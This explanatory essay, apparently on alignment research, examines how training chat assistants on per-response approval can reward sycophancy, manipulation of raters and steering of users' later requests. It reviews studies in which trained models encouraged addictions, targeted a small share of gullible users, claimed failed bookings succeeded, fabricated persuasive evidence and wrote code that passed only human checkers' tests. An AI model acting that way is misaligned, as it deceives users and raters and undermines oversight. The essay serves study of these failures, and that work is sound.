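# How an AI trained one response at a time can still steer the user's next request

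## Scoring one response at a time in a conversation that continues

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model, a program that writes text, which its developer has trained further using ratings of its answers. In much of this further training, each answer is rated on its own. The model responds to a message, a person or another program rates the response, and a small adjustment to the model makes similar responses more or less likely. The rating does not depend on what the user would have typed next.

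In actual use, each response influences what the user types next. Someone who has just read a reassuring answer about a mole on their arm will ask a different follow-up from someone the assistant told to see a doctor. Some follow-ups are easier to answer well than others, so a model whose responses tended to prompt the easy ones would get better ratings over a conversation, even though no single rating had rewarded it for doing so.

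Three claims are easy to confuse here, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that a response changes what the user goes on to ask or believe, which is true of almost any useful response. The second is that some of these changes would raise the model's later ratings, which depends on how ratings vary from one request to another. The third, which is much stronger, is that the developer's training, or a choice the developer made between models, favoured certain responses because of the later ratings they led to.

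### From judgments to a score

Most of today's methods descend from the one in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for an existing language model to imitate. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs of better and worse for each prompt. On these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and puts out a single number r. The gap between two such numbers stands for the odds that a contractor would prefer one response to the other:

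probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A wins half the time when the gap is zero and about 73% of the time when it is 1. In the last step, the assistant wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts that no contractor had labelled. Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) trained it to produce responses with a high r, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version that had learned by imitation.

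The score, or approval, can also come from other sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a large open-weight model, describes approval from a language model acting as a judge. The judge compares each new answer with a fixed reference answer on nine attributes, such as correctness and tone, and picks one of five levels from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured. Fresh human labels every two weeks helped the developer keep its judges in line with people's preferences.

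### Where the scoring stops

Reinforcement learning can also handle long sequences of actions. The quantity to maximize is then a sum over everything that follows an action,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 1 a reward ten turns away counts as much as one now. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and training of this kind goes by the name of myopic optimization.

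A developer can get the same effect by ending each training episode after one response. InstructGPT was trained this way, in what *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* calls a bandit environment. The environment presents a prompt, takes one response, gives a reward and ends the episode, so there are no later turns for a discount factor to apply to.

A prompt may still contain a long conversation. In one of its training exercises, Reflection AI gave the model a stored exchange of several turns, had it write only the last response, and based the reward on that response alone. The useful unit is therefore the request, meaning one user message together with any conversation the model sees when it answers. Per-request optimization scores each response alone and treats the requests as given. To score whole conversations, a developer has to continue the exchange with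 a real or simulated user and count later results toward the scores of earlier responses.

Developers now train models both on single responses and over longer episodes. For general helpfulness, Reflection AI cut every training conversation down to the first user message, which is a very pure case of per-request scoring. The same model also went through reinforcement learning on software engineering, web search and other multi-step tasks, and on tasks where it helped simulated users who did not always give all the information at the start. After the training with simulated users, the model began to ask unnecessary follow-up questions in ordinary conversation too, and the developer added penalties that reduced them. Since some of those tasks required follow-up questions, this looks like a habit that spread rather than a strategy for winning approval. Still, it shows that both kinds of training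 affect the same weights. Episodes may also get longer. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that reinforcement learning might run over "a week or a month at most", though not over a year. A developer can therefore choose pure per-request training for part of the work, but it is an idealization to treat a whole assistant as trained that way.

### Influence and incentive

Saying that an assistant influenced someone requires a baseline for comparison. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use an assistant that does nothing as the baseline. They track a person's cognitive state, which is everything that affects how the person evaluates the assistant's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. That state could develop in different ways, each with some probability. The assistant influences the person if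 those probabilities differ from what they would be if it did nothing.

Influence by this definition is not necessarily wrong, since maths tutors and weather forecasts also influence people. The definition is hard to apply because nobody observes the same user both with and without the assistant, and because "doing nothing" is not always a well-defined action for a product that is already part of people's daily routines. A randomized comparison can estimate the difference across a group, which is usually the best available method.

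*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides terms for a separate question, whether influence improves a learner's performance. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own outputs. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would learn to show the behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

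Their example is a system that recommends articles and is scored on how well it predicts clicks. If some readers are harder to predict, the system has an incentive to drive them away, because that would improve its score. The incentive stays hidden if the training method never connects a recommendation with the later make-up of the readership. Even when the incentive is revealed, the system may not pursue it, because steering is too hard to learn or another way to improve the score is easier. So a model's failure to steer is, by itself, weak evidence about whether its training would reward steering. Setting γ = 0 does not guarantee that the incentive stays hidden either, since Krueger and colleagues found learners that picked it up anyway in small simulated tests.

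### The gain that per-request training leaves out

All this fits into one formula. Let V(x) be the model's expected approval on request x, and let p(x) be how often x comes up once the model is in use. Average approval is the sum of p(x)V(x) over all requests. Both factors depend on the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts: V(x) because the parameters determine the responses, and p(x) because users react to responses. Training climbs along the gradient, written ∇, which is the direction of adjustment that raises a quantity fastest. By the product rule the gradient of average approval is

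Σ p(x)∇V(x) + Σ V(x)∇p(x)

and since ∇p(x) equals p(x)∇log p(x), both sums are averages over the requests that users actually send:

∇(average approval) = E[∇V(x)] + E[V(x) ∇log p(x)]

The left-hand part, the response term, is the gain from answering the current mix of requests better. The right-hand part, the request term, is the gain from changing that mix.

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, derived this split for prediction error instead of approval. In their standard example, a bank judges borrowers partly by how many credit lines they have open, so customers open more. Later work keeps the split. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) separates classical risk minimization from the model's effect on its data, and *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) describes that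 effect as an indirect one that occurs through the shift in distribution.

Per-request training follows the response term and omits the request term. If the prompts come from a fixed bank, nothing the model writes can change them. If they come from live users, the mix of prompts does change, but each training step still treats the latest batch as given. Izzo and colleagues describe such a procedure, called repeated gradient descent, which gathers new data after every deployment and then adjusts the model as though the model had no influence on that data.

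The request term is zero if the model earns the same approval on every request, or if users would send the same requests whatever the model wrote. In the first case, the model has nothing to gain from steering. Request frequencies always add up to one, so adding the same amount to every V(x) leaves the term unchanged, and only differences in approval between requests matter. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly in conversation. Suppose, for example, that half of all requests are easy ones on which the model earns 0.95 and half are hard ones on which it earns 0.60. Average approval is 0.775. If the easy share rises to 80%, average approval rises to 0.88 even though no response has improved.

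The request term is very hard to calculate directly, which is reason enough for developers to leave it out. The method of Izzo and colleagues works out how the data respond to the parameters by comparing past deployments, but it needs at least as many deployments as the model has parameters, and Beam has about 500 billion parameters. Within a single conversation, there is an easier way. A later request includes the earlier response in its text, so if we take the user's habits of reaction as fixed, the model's parameters affect the probability of that request through the probability of the earlier response. A developer who lets the conversation continue and also credits the earlier response with the next score therefore recovers the request term for those turns, without a model of the user.

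In a second invented example, a user asks for help with a broken formula in a budget spreadsheet. The complete answer repairs the formula and explains why it broke. Once the user understands, they ask the question the spreadsheet was made to answer, whether the business can afford another employee, and the model answers that less well. The steering answer only repairs the formula. The same fault turns up in the next column, so the user asks for the same repair again, which the model does quickly and well.

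| | Score now | Score on the next request | Total at γ = 0 | Total at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete answer | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Steering answer | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1.73 |

The complete answer scores 0.02 higher when each request is scored separately, but the steering answer scores 0.33 higher when scores are summed over two turns. Any discount factor γ above 0.02/0.35, or about 0.06, is enough to favour the steering answer. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the incentive to steer is present at every value of γ because the later score is always available, and setting γ to 0 is meant to keep that incentive hidden. The steering answer contains no lie, and a model could produce it without planning to, just by being brief.

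The margin of 0.02 is also somewhat doubtful. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and a judge using a five-level scale would often give these two answers the same score. Over enough samples the complete answer should still score higher on average, but training would favour it only weakly. When steering barely lowers the score of the present response, per-request training doesn't encourage steering and does little to remove it.

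Leaving out the request term does not stop training from rewarding influence that gets immediate approval or engagement. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but reduces the reader's trust later. A system that counts only the present click will choose clickbait, while one with a longer view would not. OpenAI's first statement on the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), similarly said that the company had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Flattery that wins a thumbs-up and leaves the user overconfident is influence, and per-request training can reward it. But the flattering response is rewarded only for the thumbs-up, not for the requests the overconfident user makes afterward.

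### Teaching, clarifying and steering

The request term rewards a response for raising the next score, whether the reason is good or bad. Suppose the assistant asks which of two spreadsheets the user means. The question may score poorly because it answers nothing, but the next response can be far better, so a two-turn sum rewards the question in the same way it rewarded the steering answer. It also rewards a lesson that helps the user ask sharper questions. Per-request training removes the reward for these gains along with the reward for steering, unless the rater looks ahead and approves of the question for what it will make possible. A training method called MONA relies on this kind of approval.

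A change in the user's next request is not in itself a sign of trouble. Krueger and colleagues do not want to prevent changes of preference that come from good arguments or evidence, and they add that removing an incentive to change people is different from giving the system an incentive to keep them as they are. Carroll and colleagues point to teaching assistants and therapy chatbots, which people may use mainly because they want to be influenced. Under their strict test, influence is unambiguously desirable if the person would prefer the assistant's behaviour to having no assistant, judged from every state of mind the person could reach. Teaching a pupil fractions probably passes, because the pupil would approve both before and after the lesson. Turning a man into a conspiracy theorist fails, because his earlier self would object, even if his later self were pleased. Carroll and colleagues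 concede that in many settings only an assistant that does nothing would pass.

For an assistant trained on approval, a rougher distinction is often enough. The worrying cases are those in which later approval rises because the user has become easier to please, or needs the same help again, while being served no better. One example is the spreadsheet user who returns for an identical repair. A user who has learned to ask a harder question is close to the opposite, and the model's score may well drop as a result.

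Per-request training leaves out the gain from influencing a user's later requests, but that gain can return in other ways. If the rater reads a response before scoring it, the response may change the rater's views, and that influence then counts within a single score. The reward for a response may also depend on the user's next message. A developer may train several versions one response at a time and then choose between them using results that build up over many requests. OpenAI, for example, tried out candidate models on small groups of users and looked at thumbs-up rates and patterns of use, among other measures. And a developer who retrains on recent conversations trains on requests that the previous model helped bring about.

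## Raising a response's own score by changing the rater's mind

A response can raise its own score by changing what the rater believes, even if there is no second request, because the rater scores it after reading it. Suppose a user asks whether magnesium tablets will cure their insomnia, and the assistant makes a confident, well-organized case that they will. The user is persuaded and clicks thumbs-up because the answer now looks correct.

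In the formula for average approval, this gain is part of V(x), the approval on the present request, so per-request training favours it like any other improvement. The user also carries the new belief into the next request and asks which brand to buy. This second effect is a by-product, since training would have favoured the same response if the user had closed the window right after rating it.

A paid rater never sends the next request, so the effect on requests comes later, when the trained model writes to users in the same persuasive way. Many developers also put a reward model between the rater and the assistant. A response can't persuade a fixed reward model, but it is trained to imitate the judgments people made after reading responses. If a way of writing tended to persuade those people, the reward model will score it highly.

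### A person whose standards can change

Standard reinforcement learning assumes a single, fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption in their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, where both the state of the outside world, s, and the person's cognitive state, θ, can change at every step. An action a by the assistant leads to a new pair (s′, θ′) with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, so the same action can receive different rewards depending on which version of the person evaluates it. The developer has to choose which version's evaluation counts, and in practice that choice often follows from when they happen to collect the score.

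The main example is a man called Bob, who starts out with no interest in conspiracy theories. At each step the assistant can show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his original outlook. Each exposure is worth −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his altered ones. Doing nothing counts as zero here.

One way to score the assistant is in real time. Bob judges each action according to his state of mind when the assistant takes it, and the total is the sum of R_θt over the steps t. Carroll and colleagues place recommender systems that maximize clicks over time in this group, since each click comes from the user's current state of mind. The alternative is to score after the fact, with Bob judging everything that happened according to his state of mind at the end.

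| Exposures in a row | Total scored in real time | Total scored after the fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | +300 |

If Bob rates each exposure in real time, the first lowers the total score by 100, the second makes up that loss, and influencing him yields a net gain only at the third step. So a system with a horizon of one step would not influence him. If Bob rates after the fact, a single exposure is enough, because it has already changed him by the time he judges it.

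Carroll and colleagues consider standard training on human feedback closest to after-the-fact scoring, since people compare responses they have already read. They also list it among the myopic methods, since each episode ends after one response. Both descriptions are right, and together they mean that Bob isn't protected. A short horizon would protect him only if the score reflected his views before he read the response, and setting the discount factor to zero doesn't ensure that.

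The numbers are exaggerated, since one message rarely converts anyone. But training compares responses with one another, so a style that leaves even slightly more raters convinced will become more common. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers fit other stories, including some in which the influence looks desirable. For example, one could replace the conspiracy theories with an opera that Bob dreads and then loves.

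### Why a longer horizon both adds and removes influence

Bob's case makes a short horizon look safer, at least under real-time scoring. Krueger and colleagues had favoured keeping systems myopic, but others had found one-step examples of harmful influence or argued that some influence disappears with a longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon.

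The horizon limits what a system can discover. If a manipulation takes five steps, a learner whose episodes last three steps never completes it during training, so training never rewards it. A longer horizon allows longer manipulations as well as all the short ones. The same limit applies to useful influence, such as teaching someone a concept that takes several lessons.

The length of the horizon also determines whether influence increases total reward. Influencing someone usually means giving up some reward now. If the AI gives up C once and then gains an extra g per step, its total is higher after more than C/g further steps. For Bob, C and g are both 100, so this takes more than one further step, and the net gain first appears at the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible cognitive states, in a deterministic world where the change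 cannot be undone. If the long-run average reward per step after influence exceeds the best average without it by any fixed margin, influence is optimal under real-time scoring once the horizon is long enough.

The remaining effect goes the other way, because a system with a short horizon can miss the reward it later loses by influencing people. In a version of Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example with invented numbers, an honest article earns 10 from a trusting reader and clickbait earns 12, but a reader disillusioned by clickbait yields only 5 on the next visit. A system that looks one step ahead picks clickbait every time, because 12 is more than 10. Over two visits, though, starting with clickbait earns 17, while starting with the honest article earns at least 20. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

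Training a chat assistant one response at a time therefore limits what it can discover and which investments are worthwhile, but leaves the clickbait problem in full. Changing the horizon alone cannot fix both problems, because lengthening it to expose the harm from clickbait also gives the system time to make up the reward it loses while converting Bob.

### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs-up

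These examples show that influencing the rater would raise a response's score under certain scoring rules. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of whether a language model actually learns to do this. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The result is now an older one, and the models tested are small by current standards.

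The experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained chat model from Meta. Another language model, in most settings a second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, played the user and was prompted to rate each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. Training used an iterated form of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad. This suits thumbs-up data because users seldom rate two answers to the same question.

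In each round, the current model held conversations from 160 starting situations per environment, and the simulated user rated them. Williams and colleagues then updated the model using only the best-rated sixteenth, as positive examples, and the worst-rated sixteenth, as negative examples. They repeated this with each new version until ratings stopped rising. The process imitates a company that deploys a chatbot, collects reactions and retrains it.

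Two of the four environments each consist of one user message and one reply. In *therapy-talk*, a user describes a problem such as gambling or drinking to a therapy chatbot. In *political-questions*, the user's wording reveals their political leaning. Both are strictly per-request training, since there is no later turn to reward.

The model became harmful within a few rounds of training. Before training, it behaved almost faultlessly in these settings, apart from some flattery of political views. After training, it encouraged addictions and agreed with extreme opinions. In one example, a pharmacist with a scratch-card habit asks whether she could sell medication from work to pay for more cards, and the trained model praises the plan and suggests how to keep colleagues from noticing. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the 27-billion-parameter version.

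The pharmacist wanted permission from the start, and the simulated user was set up to reward whoever gave it, so the example doesn't show anyone's mind changing. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour feedback gaming, meaning that the model exploits flaws in how the user already judges, and they keep the word tampering for deeper and more lasting changes to the user. The one-turn environments show that a single score can reward a response for telling people what they want to hear, but they don't show a response changing the user's mind, as in Bob's case. With a real user, encouragement would presumably strengthen the wish to gamble, and the next message would reflect that, but the simulation stops before that message.

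### Finding the two users in a hundred

Most people would not thank a therapist for encouraging their addiction, so in a training signal averaged over many users, they might be expected to outweigh the few who would. Williams and colleagues tested this in *therapy-talk* by making only some of the users gameable, meaning that the chatbot could get positive feedback from them by harmful means. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

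Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and kept giving the others proper advice. This follows from the objective, because treating the two kinds of user differently earns the highest total score. As a result, average behaviour can look fine while a small group gets terrible advice.

The model could learn the harmful behaviour without the word "gullible" in the notes. In a variant with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, and the model learned the behaviour faster than before. Perhaps an explicit warning that someone is gullible had made the safety-trained model more careful. In another variant, where the opening messages gave only faint clues, the model struggled to tell the users apart with one turn but had no trouble with two. When the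 openings were identical, so only further conversation could distinguish the users, 75% of conversations with gameable users turned harmful, against 20% of the others. An extra turn therefore gives a model a chance to find out which kind of user it is talking to, separate from any chance to change that user.

The researchers also had one trained model write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, a man asked whether to take methamphetamine to get through his shifts, and the reasoning included the aim of validating his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy. This is weak evidence of a plan to secure future requests, because *therapy-talk* has one turn and nothing in the training rewarded a return visit. The model also had not written out any reasoning during training, and it was strongly prompted to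 name ever deeper motives. Williams and colleagues doubt that such text reliably reflects how the model arrives at its answers.

### When the conversation has a second turn

The other two environments lasted two turns, and they contain the clearest cases of steering. In *booking-assistance*, the user wants, say, three theatre tickets. The assistant calls a booking tool, which returns an error that the user cannot see. Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the assistant admitted the error. The trained model instead claimed that the booking had gone through, asked for more details as though it had not yet tried to book, or cast doubt on the plan so that the user would no longer want the tickets or ask about them, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

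In *action-advice*, the user wonders whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking or online bingo. After the assistant's first reply, another model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and a random draw based on that estimate determines whether they do. The simulation gives those who go ahead a good experience, which can raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk.

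Williams and colleagues averaged the ratings over the whole conversation, so this was not per-request training. When a conversation ranked in the top sixteenth, every reply in it became a positive example. The first reply therefore got credit for the rating of the second, exactly as in the two-turn sum that favoured the half-finished spreadsheet repair. These results show what can happen when training counts a later score, but they are little evidence about training that scores each response alone.

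They do not isolate the effect of the later score either, because a false confirmation pleases the user at once, and a doubtful remark about the weather may well get a better immediate rating than an admission of failure. One could separate the two effects by training on the same conversations twice, first with each reply scored alone and then with the average. If the nudging appeared only in the second run, the later rating would be the cause.

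In exploratory runs of up to 10 steps, Williams and colleagues saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour over runs of one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and regard their method as too weak an optimizer for longer conversations. That explanation is plausible. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the incentive may have been present at 10 steps without being revealed to this learner. The experiments therefore neither confirm nor refute the prediction that longer horizons bring more manipulation.

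### Why filtering the training data did not solve it

An obvious remedy is to keep bad conversations out of training. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, veto harmful ones. They tried a plain instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used vetoed conversations as negative examples. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was consistently the best.

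In *booking-assistance*, the filter stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. This happened even though the filter model was given the failed tool call and told that hiding an error from the user is deceptive. A suggestion to reconsider the trip is harder to catch than a false confirmation because it looks like ordinary advice unless it is read alongside the failed booking. A filter of this kind removes the crude ways of steering users but leaves the reward for steering in place.

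In *therapy-talk* and *political-questions*, the filter did catch most of the plainly harmful conversations, and what remained looked mostly harmless. The model still became harmful, apparently by generalizing from borderline cases that passed the filter.

Mixing in safety data worked no better. Williams and colleagues added two public collections of human judgments about harmful and harmless answers, up to 75% of the training data in some runs, and harmful behaviour in *therapy-talk* barely fell. But scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity improved, so a developer relying on them would have thought the model safer. Even without the safety data, these tests detected little of the harmful behaviour, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Someone checking for this behaviour would have to look at the kinds of users the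 model was trained on, which outsiders usually cannot do.

### Human raters who came to believe wrong answers

The users in the studies so far were all language models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested people. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the general method behind InstructGPT. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs. Each episode consisted of a single answer, and the researchers did not intend to make the models misleading.

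For the passages, the researchers used two reward models. One imitated people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers. There were too few human judgments of the programs to do the same, so the researchers rewarded passing the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that human checkers mostly rely on a few simple tests of their own.

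They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Readers had three minutes per question, programmers had ten, and correct judgments earned higher pay. The false-positive rates below are the share of wrong answers that people accepted, counting only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training.

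| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, imitated judgments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The models mainly became better at getting wrong answers accepted. The models trained on passages invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for the wrong choice. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the checkers' own tests. In one example, its program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, against 58.3% for the earlier version, but passed every test the human checker wrote. The raters used their full three minutes on the passages both times, and the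 programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so the raters were not making less effort.

This comes much closer to changing a rater's mind than the example of the gambler who wanted permission. The raters had a financial reason to find the right answer, but after reading the model's response they believed the wrong one. None of them had taken part in the training, so the persuasiveness the model learned from an automatic score carried over to real people. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less when they were wrong. This suggests that the cause was the flawed approval signal rather than reinforcement learning itself.

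The result calls for caution, partly because the raters were hurried. The passages ran to about 5,000 tokens, which hardly anyone can read properly in three minutes, and even before training, raters were wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with two options. However, much of the feedback that developers collect is probably at least as hurried. The comparison is also between two versions of a model, so it measures the influence that training added, not the influence of having an assistant at all. And since the raters only gave verdicts, it is reasonable to infer that a false belief would shape their next request, but the study didn't test this.

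It is also unclear whether the invented statistics count as deception. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites both 2024 experiments as evidence that optimizing for feedback can induce manipulation or dishonesty, but it separates deception from hallucination when it looks for the source of fabricated claims. The distinction hardly affects what the rater comes to believe, but it matters to a developer because a method that detects deliberate lies may miss confident errors. When Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, it did little better than chance on their own models.

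### How far simulated users can be trusted

A simulated user's preferences come from its prompt and its training. If the prompt describes someone looking for an excuse to drink, the simulated user will rate encouragement highly, and a model that learns to encourage has learned something about the prompt. Williams and colleagues admit that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, in particular a booking tool that always fails and risky choices that reliably turn out well.

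Their main reply is that, given the 2% result, the simulation need not describe typical users, because a small minority who reward harmful answers would be enough. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. They add that an experiment on real users would be expensive and, with topics like addiction, hard to justify ethically. They cite Wen and colleagues for evidence from humans, and argue that paid raters should be harder to game than users because the model usually knows nothing about the individual rater.

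The 2% argument is sound, but it assumes that the vulnerable minority consistently rewards bad advice and that something in the conversation identifies them. The experiments supplied both conditions. The argument from human evidence is weaker, because Wen's raters accepted wrong answers about passages and programs, which is very different from real people rewarding a chatbot for encouraging them to gamble.

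Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) reused three of the environments in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, testing 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They made half the users gameable and used a different training method, GRPO, which generates several responses to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. Models again learned to treat gameable users worse, but the effect of size depended on the environment. Larger models exploited gameable users less in *therapy-talk* (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm) but more in *action-advice* (+0.81) and *political-questions* (+0.72).

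To find the reason, Eshuijs and colleagues changed *action-advice* step by step until it resembled *therapy-talk*. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. The link nearly reversed only when they also removed differences in writing style between the two kinds of user. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason to take care, and also to be better at noticing when someone is seeking approval.

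These results limit the earlier ones. Some of the larger chat models showed little or no harmful exploitation in *therapy-talk*, the environment behind the 2% finding. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training did exploit gameable users there, so the protection came from safety training, not size. The training method probably matters too, because GRPO can reinforce only what a model already writes fairly often in reply to a given prompt, whereas the KTO procedure picked the 10 best-rated conversations out of 160 and could include a rare harmful reply. Harm was also not the only way to earn a higher simulated reward, since replies that asked the user a question tended to score higher in the two advice settings. But the users were language models, and when Eshuijs and colleagues checked the model that supplied the rewards against a second one, the two agreed poorly.

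Evidence from real users' reactions shows a much milder effect. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to earn users' "Love" reactions to its messages. The share of responses containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most strongly trained version, because affectionate goodbyes had often received such reactions. The chatbot had learned to use a surface feature that people like, and the rise is no evidence that anyone's beliefs changed. If anything, a goodbye tends to end the conversation, so training for immediate approval may have reduced the number of later requests.

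## When the user's next message is part of the training signal

A developer who trains on single responses can wait to score each one until the user has replied, so that an annoyed reply lowers the score and a grateful one raises it. Each training step still adjusts the model on one response, without adding up scores from later turns, but the score now depends on how the user replied.

Let o be the next message and f(x, y, o) the score that response y to request x gets once o has arrived. The expected score is

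Σ p(o | x, y) f(x, y, o)

summed over all the messages the user might send. A response can raise this sum by earning a better f on the messages users would have sent anyway. It can also raise it by changing p(o | x, y), that is, by making the high-scoring messages more likely. This second gain is a one-turn version of the request term, and setting the discount factor to zero doesn't remove it. How much harm it could do depends on which messages score well, and developers have made very different choices about that.

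### Complaints as penalties

The simplest choice is to penalize a response when the user's next message expresses dissatisfaction. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer partly this way, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company releases the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs tests and can release a new version about every five hours. In a randomized comparison, the updated Composer 1.5 drew 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and its edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often.

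A model can draw fewer complaints by doing better work or by doing less work. Composer, whose reward depended partly on the edits it made, learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues say the editing rate would have dropped steeply if they had not noticed and changed the reward function. They describe the model as recognizing the loophole, but ordinary trial and reward would produce the same habit without that insight.

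They also argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulation, because people trying to get something done will object, so each exploit works like a bug report. This is plausible for code, which often fails visibly, but much less so for health advice, because someone persuaded to take magnesium tablets may not notice if the advice was bad.

### Rereading a response in hindsight

A complaint contains more information than a bad mark, since it often explains what was wrong. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use that information without turning it into a rating. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has the model look at its own response twice. The first time, it sees only the conversation x that led to the response. The second time, the prompt also contains the user's next message o, with an instruction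 to use it as guidance. The model doesn't write anything new. It only computes how probable each token (a word or piece of a word) of the original response is in each case. The difference is the token's advantage:

A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

Here y_i is the i-th token, y_<i stands for the tokens before it, and π is the probability the model assigns. Training then adjusts the parameters in the direction

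Σ A_i ∇log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

with each A_i treated as a fixed number. If a token had a probability of 0.20 at first and 0.05 in hindsight, its advantage is −1.39 and it becomes less likely in future. If the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.40, the advantage is +0.69. In one example, a user demands a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. The complaint lowers the probability of the words after "yes", so training discourages those words in particular.

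On average, this update moves the model's ordinary predictions toward its hindsight predictions. It needs no reward model or human labels, but it does need a next message. The last response in a conversation therefore produces no update, whether the user left satisfied or disgusted.

In their main test, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection of real ChatGPT conversations rich in corrections and complaints. These gave about 50,000 combinations of history, response and next message. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B improved on all the main benchmarks. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers, from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and from 62.5 to 63.3 on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained much more on AlpacaEval (37.9 to 46.1) but lost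 1.2 points on hard maths and coding prompts. Training on a random sample of conversations, not selected for feedback, still improved Qwen3-8B slightly on AlpacaEval and IFEval.

When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the old ChatGPT answers directly, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9. The users' reactions must therefore have contributed something to the gains that the answers alone did not.

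A second set of experiments used live updates and simulated users. One simulated user wanted short, casual summaries suitable for beginners. After 50 interactions, the trained model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200 interactions, it did so in over 95%. When the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, the style of the model's summaries soon reversed too.

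### What the method assumes about users

To explain why this might serve users, Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a deliberately idealized model. It supposes that users choose their next message according to

p(o | x, y) ∝ p(o | x) exp(r(x, y, o))

The factor p(o | x) covers what this user tends to write at such a point in any case. The exponential tilts the choice toward messages that will bring the user a higher reward r in the rest of the conversation. A second assumption is that the model, when it sees o, updates like a perfect Bayesian reasoner who asks which response would have led to this message. The advantage of a whole response, averaged over the messages it tends to produce, then comes to

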